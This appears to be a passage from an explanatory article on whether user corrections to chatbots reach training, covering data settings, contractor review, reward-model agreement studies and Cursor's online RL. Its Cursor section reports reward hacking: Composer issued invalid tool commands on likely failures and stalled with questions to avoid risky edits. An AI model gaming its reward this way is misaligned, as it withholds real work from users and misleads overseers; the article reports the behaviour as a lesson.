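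A random sample of chats has the same weakness. If 2% of users are susceptible, a sample of 500 chats from different users will include only about ten from susceptible users. Williams and colleagues recommend closely inspecting suspicious answers to the kinds of prompts used in training. A company could start with the conversations where approval rose most after an update, and have specialists judge the answers without seeing the users' ratings.

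## Does the feedback reach training?

A correction has to pass several stages before it can change a model, and most corrections probably fail at one of them. Account settings and business contracts exclude many chats, people read only a sample of the rest, and a reward model doesn't match every preference in its training data. No major developer publishes the whole process, so nobody outside the companies can trace a correction from a chat to a change in the model.

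### Settings and contracts

Suppose a chatbot says that two countries signed a treaty in 1846, and a user types, "No, they signed it in 1848." The model can use the right date for the rest of the chat, but its weights stay the same.

The product may also save the correction as a memory for that user. ChatGPT might then give her the right date for months while still giving everyone else the wrong one, 1846.

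Whether a company may train on a user's chat depends mostly on the user's account. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* sets out most of the rules for ChatGPT. Anthropic has two pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one for its consumer plans and one for business customers. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers personal use of Gemini, but work and school accounts may have different terms.

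| Account | May the company train on chats? | What pressing a rating button changes | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user turns it off | OpenAI may train on the whole rated conversation even after an opt-out | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, and OpenAI's API | Not by default | API customers can opt in to sharing feedback | November 2026 (API feedback: August 2026) |
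| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user allows it, or after a safety flag | Anthropic may train on the whole rated conversation | August 2026 |
| Claude for Work and Anthropic's API | Not by default | Anthropic may train on the whole rated conversation | August 2026 |
| Gemini, with "Keep Activity" on | Yes | Google saves the feedback with the user's other activity | August 2026 |
| Gemini, with "Keep Activity" off | No | Google may use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | August 2026 |

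If a user has opted out of training, a correction typed into the chat normally stays out of the training data. If the user also presses thumbs-down, the correction may be included, along with the rest of the conversation. At Google, that can include uploaded files and material from connected apps. Someone who opted out for privacy therefore has to give up much of that privacy to report even a small error, such as a wrong date.

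Employers can also prevent this feedback, since the owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for the whole organisation.

The business exclusions probably deprive developers of some of their best corrections. A doctor who uses ChatGPT for Healthcare may notice a wrong dose, but by default OpenAI doesn't train on what she types there. OpenAI may use her corrections when she asks about a treaty on a free account, although she knows no more history than most people. Companies can pay specialists for medical judgements instead, but those specialists aren't treating the patient and won't see how the advice turned out.

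The main settings also have exceptions. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even when the user has turned training off. Codex, its coding agent, has a separate training setting for the surrounding files and context. Temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini and incognito chats in Claude are not used for ordinary model training, so corrections typed in them normally don't reach training.

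### Anthropic's change in 2025

Anthropic previously didn't train on customers' chats unless they gave permission, for instance by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (December 2024). The company told them this in a dialog box when they gave feedback.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for its consumer plans and asked existing users to decide by 8 October whether to allow training on their new and resumed chats (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Users who had not chosen by then had to do so before they could continue using Claude. The new terms did not apply to business customers.

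Anthropic presented the new policy as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because it allowed training unless the user disabled the setting. Both descriptions are fair. Users did see the question, but someone who clicks through a pop-up without reading it is likely to keep the preselected option.

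Before the change, Anthropic could train on a correction typed into Claude only if the user pressed a feedback button or gave permission in some other way. Anthropic can now search all the chats of consenting users for corrections, including those from people who never rate anything.

### How long a correction remains available

Weeks or months can pass before a company next trains its model, so a correction is more likely to be useful if the company keeps it for a while. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training. If the user doesn't, it keeps them for 30 days under the 2025 terms. It keeps rated conversations for five years either way.

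Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period. With Keep Activity off, it stores chats for 72 hours. But if human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it from their history.

Under OpenAI's August 2026 rules, a later opt-out covers new conversations, whereas Anthropic promises, in the July 2026 version of *How long do you store my data?*, to leave both old and new chats out of future training. Neither company offers to remove a chat from a model it has already trained, and Anthropic says that the data stay in finished models and in training runs already under way. A user who deletes a chat after realising that her correction was wrong may therefore be too late to keep it out of a model.

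### Filters and sampling

OpenAI told 404 Media that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter before contractors read them. OpenAI released this small model in 2026 to find and mask personal details in text. In its description of the model, the company warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and can mask too much or too little when there is little context, "especially in short sequences".

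Corrections are often short, so if the filter wrongly masked "1848", a reviewer would learn that the date was wrong but not what it should have been. This would matter because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that feedback helped a model repair errors much more when it included the fix. OpenAI hasn't published how often its filter wrongly masks corrections.

A company can also store a user's correction without the evidence needed to check it. When someone rates an answer from Claude, Anthropic stores the conversation but not the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive. Suppose Claude misreads a lease in a user's Drive, and she replies that the notice period is two months. Unless she or Claude quoted the clause in the chat, a reviewer can't check her correction against the lease.

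Most eligible chats never reach a human reader. Google says that people review "a subset of chats". ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If each user had just one conversation a week and 500 contractors each read 250 conversations a week, the contractors would read about one conversation in 7,200.

A program can search far more chats than that, as in the conversational feedback research described earlier. The big companies don't disclose whether they search all of their eligible chats for corrections, or what they do with the results.

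### Project Lily

The best account of what happens to the sampled chats comes from leaked documents. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 404 Media, 14 September 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts for OpenAI. For each prompt, a contractor summarizes what he thinks the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT-generated answers.

In these tasks, OpenAI therefore records the contractor's verdict rather than the user's. Some tasks show a whole conversation, so a contractor may see the message about 1848 and prefer an answer with that date. A contractor who sees only the original question has to know the date or look it up.

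The summary also includes the contractor's guess about what the user wants. Suppose a user writes, "My manager has been reading my emails. Is that normal?" She may want to know whether it is legal, or she may want someone to agree that it's unpleasant. The procedure doesn't include asking her, so a contractor who assumes she wants sympathy may give the best rating to a kind answer that leaves out the law.

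The contractors all work from the same guides, one of which asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so they could all make the same mistake about what users want. By following the guides, they are also partly applying OpenAI's taste, the first of the roles that Coyne distinguishes.

Contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, including what she has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where she lives. The summary may improve their guesses, but it also reveals more about her to a stranger. The dashboard doesn't show usernames, and the guide requires contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information.

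Having contractors rate responses instead of users helps because the contractors aren't the ones being flattered. The documents show OpenAI using these ratings to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

Few users seem to know that people may read their chats. In some of the prompts that Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about this, the company didn't answer, and it pointed to a help page only after publication. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) argues that European law required OpenAI to inform people when it collected the data. The argument rests on a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case about a different organisation.

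Other companies use human readers too. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it does so for users who allow training, and Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. In *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, Smith (2025) relays interviews with four contract workers who said they had seen real names, phone numbers and email addresses while reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbots.

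### Outvoted, or used only as a measurement

Even a correction that becomes a preference comparison can be outweighed by other comparisons. Suppose the training data contain three comparisons that favour the wrong date, 1846, and a user's correction adds one for the right date, 1848. The reward model learns a gap of ln(1/3), or −1.10, against 1848. A second correction shrinks the gap to −0.41, a third brings it to zero, and a fourth puts 1848 ahead. Each of the first three corrections weakens the preference for the wrong date, but the users who sent them might see no difference.

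Human ratings can also be used to measure a model without training it. Google told Engadget that it uses its raters' combined scores this way. According to its 2026 privacy notice, reviewers also suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models. The two statements are compatible if Google uses the scores mainly for measurement and the suggested responses for training, but it doesn't say how it divides them.

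### Preferences the reward model doesn't follow

A comparison can reach the training data and still have no visible effect. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. It used two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained only on three other datasets, and the second on those three and HH-RLHF.

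For each pair, the researchers checked whether a model gave a higher score to the answer the human had chosen. The first model did so for 57% of pairs and the second for 74%. The paper calls the remaining 26% alignment resistance, meaning that the reward model still gives the rejected answer a higher score.

Comparing the two models on each pair sorts the pairs into four groups. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label each text as helpful or not and harmful or not, and derived a preference from the labels. The last column covers only pairs where those labels favoured one answer.

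| Effect of training on HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Model came to agree with the human | 26% | 74% |
| Model agreed before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Model disagreed before and after | 18% | 34% |
| Model agreed before but not after | 8% | 47% |

The 8% in the last row are pairs where the model came to disagree with someone's choice after training on it. This can happen because a reward model has one set of weights for all pairs, so learning from thousands of other comparisons can lower the score of a particular chosen answer. Many pairs also had nearly equal scores, so a small shift was enough to reverse their order.

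In the third row, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human about two times in three, which suggests that many of those human choices were mistakes or close calls. The 26% is therefore not the share of good feedback that disappears. The two models could also be making the same mistakes, although they were trained independently.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that 20% of the human choices were wrong, which is in the middle of the range that seemed plausible for HH-RLHF earlier. The reward model rejected 26% of all the choices. At best, these included every wrong choice, and the remaining 6% made up 7.5% of the sound choices. At worst, every choice it rejected was sound, so it rejected 32.5% of the sound choices.

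The 26% is also close to the 25% that *RLTHF* found with a different reward model, so the cause may lie more in the dataset than in OpenAssistant's models. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither answer in 73% of pairs, and when Revel and colleagues read examples, they often couldn't tell the two answers apart either.

The reward model learned a general preference for harmless text. The researchers estimated how much each feature of a text added to its score, comparing texts with the same prompt and holding the other features constant. Before training on HH-RLHF, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, while the amount that eloquence added to the score fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

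Thousands of comparisons can teach a reward model to prefer harmless answers in general, but only a few will concern any one date, such as that of the user's treaty. A reward model that has learned the general preference well may still score the wrong date, 1846, above the correct one, 1848.

Style can also decide close cases. When another language model reworded 1% of the pairs while trying to keep their meaning, agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The researchers traced the drop to changes in how positive the texts sounded.

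OpenAssistant's reward models have only 435 million parameters, and large companies' current reward models may fit more of their training data. Outsiders can't check this, because the companies publish neither the models nor the comparisons used to train them. GPT-4 Turbo's labels are also a weak point, because some changed when the researchers used other models to label the data.

### Retraining within hours

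In some products, user feedback reaches training quickly. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it by continuing to type. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on these reactions. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. They wrote that most other developers use fixed datasets or paid raters and release a new model every few months.

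In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15. With a 10% chance, the expected reward is −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. Training this way teaches the model when to withhold a suggestion as well as what to suggest.

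The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement, though a different one from writing better code.

Cursor releases updates quickly partly because its training method uses reactions to a model's behaviour to estimate how to change that same model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new model and collect new reactions, because the old ones were to the previous model. A slow developer faces a similar problem when it trains on complaints about last year's model, because some of them concern mistakes that the current model doesn't make.

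In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model for larger coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights, and runs a set of tests before release.

In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor gave no margins of error. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so shorter waits may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

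Whether code survives is a better sign of quality than a click, because a programmer who soon finds a fault will probably delete the code. But code with a security hole that nobody notices for a year would still count as a success.

Fast loops can also teach bad habits quickly. In one of two cases Cursor reports, the company initially discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Training then taught Composer to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. The case shows that filtering out one kind of failure can encourage it.

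The other habit was asking questions to put off risky edits, since Composer couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Edits became much rarer until the company noticed and changed the reward. (Meta's training on hearts had the opposite effect and cut the number of follow-up questions.)

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users, because they want their work done. That is true of code that fails to run, but much less true of advice, where users often approve of flattery and can't easily check the facts. The Composer loop also loses information by converting a user's reaction into a reward. If a programmer types, "No, use the date library we already have," the reward can mark the edit as unwelcome without recording which library was right.

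### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic and OpenAI describe on their pages what they may do with feedback, but neither reports how many corrections it collected last year, how many it used, or what changed as a result. Anthropic explains in general terms that human reviewers judge several responses for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and OpenAI writes that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations.

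RLinf's open-source imitation of Cursor's Tab loop shows how much more a developer could reveal. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes the system, in which anyone can trace a user's reaction from the keyboard to the model update. If the user presses Tab, the software reports an acceptance. If she makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, it reports a rejection. Because the rule is public, outsiders can see that the software reports a rejection even when a programmer is still checking a suggestion and accepts it after 12 seconds.

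A large company wouldn't have to publish its code or its users' chats to be much more informative. A few totals for each model release would show where corrections get lost:

| Stage | Figure the company could publish |
|---|---|
| Settings and contracts | Share of chats open to training, for personal and business accounts |
| Filters | Share of corrections in which the filter masks the corrected word or number |
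| Sampling | Share of eligible corrections that a person or program examines |
| Interpretation | How often a rater's summary matches what the user says she wanted |
| Reward model | Share of expert-checked corrections it follows, and the weight of its score in training |
| Finished model | Change in errors on new questions of the kind that users corrected |

The interpretation figure would require asking some users, with their consent, to read the rater's summary of their request. It would probably be the easiest of the six figures to collect, and it would show directly how much Project Lily's guesses matter.

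Measuring the last figure requires an experiment, because a new model may fix an old mistake for other reasons, such as better pretraining data. The company could sort its checked corrections by topic and train the model on those from a random half of the topics. If errors fell more on these topics than on the others, the corrections would account for the difference. An independent auditor could select the random half and grade the model's answers, so nobody would have to take the company's word.

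Outsiders could try a weaker version without any help. They would collect 200 obscure facts that a chatbot gets wrong and choose 100 at random. Many volunteers who allow training on their chats would then correct the chatbot on those 100 and press thumbs-down. When the next model came out, the outsiders would test it on all 200. If it got 45% of the corrected facts right and 30% of the others, the gap would be slightly more than two standard errors.

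A result like that would be good evidence that feedback reaches training. Finding no gap would prove little, since feedback from a few dozen volunteers could easily be left out of the sample or outweighed by other data. The company might also mistake so many similar messages for an attempt to manipulate its model and filter them out.
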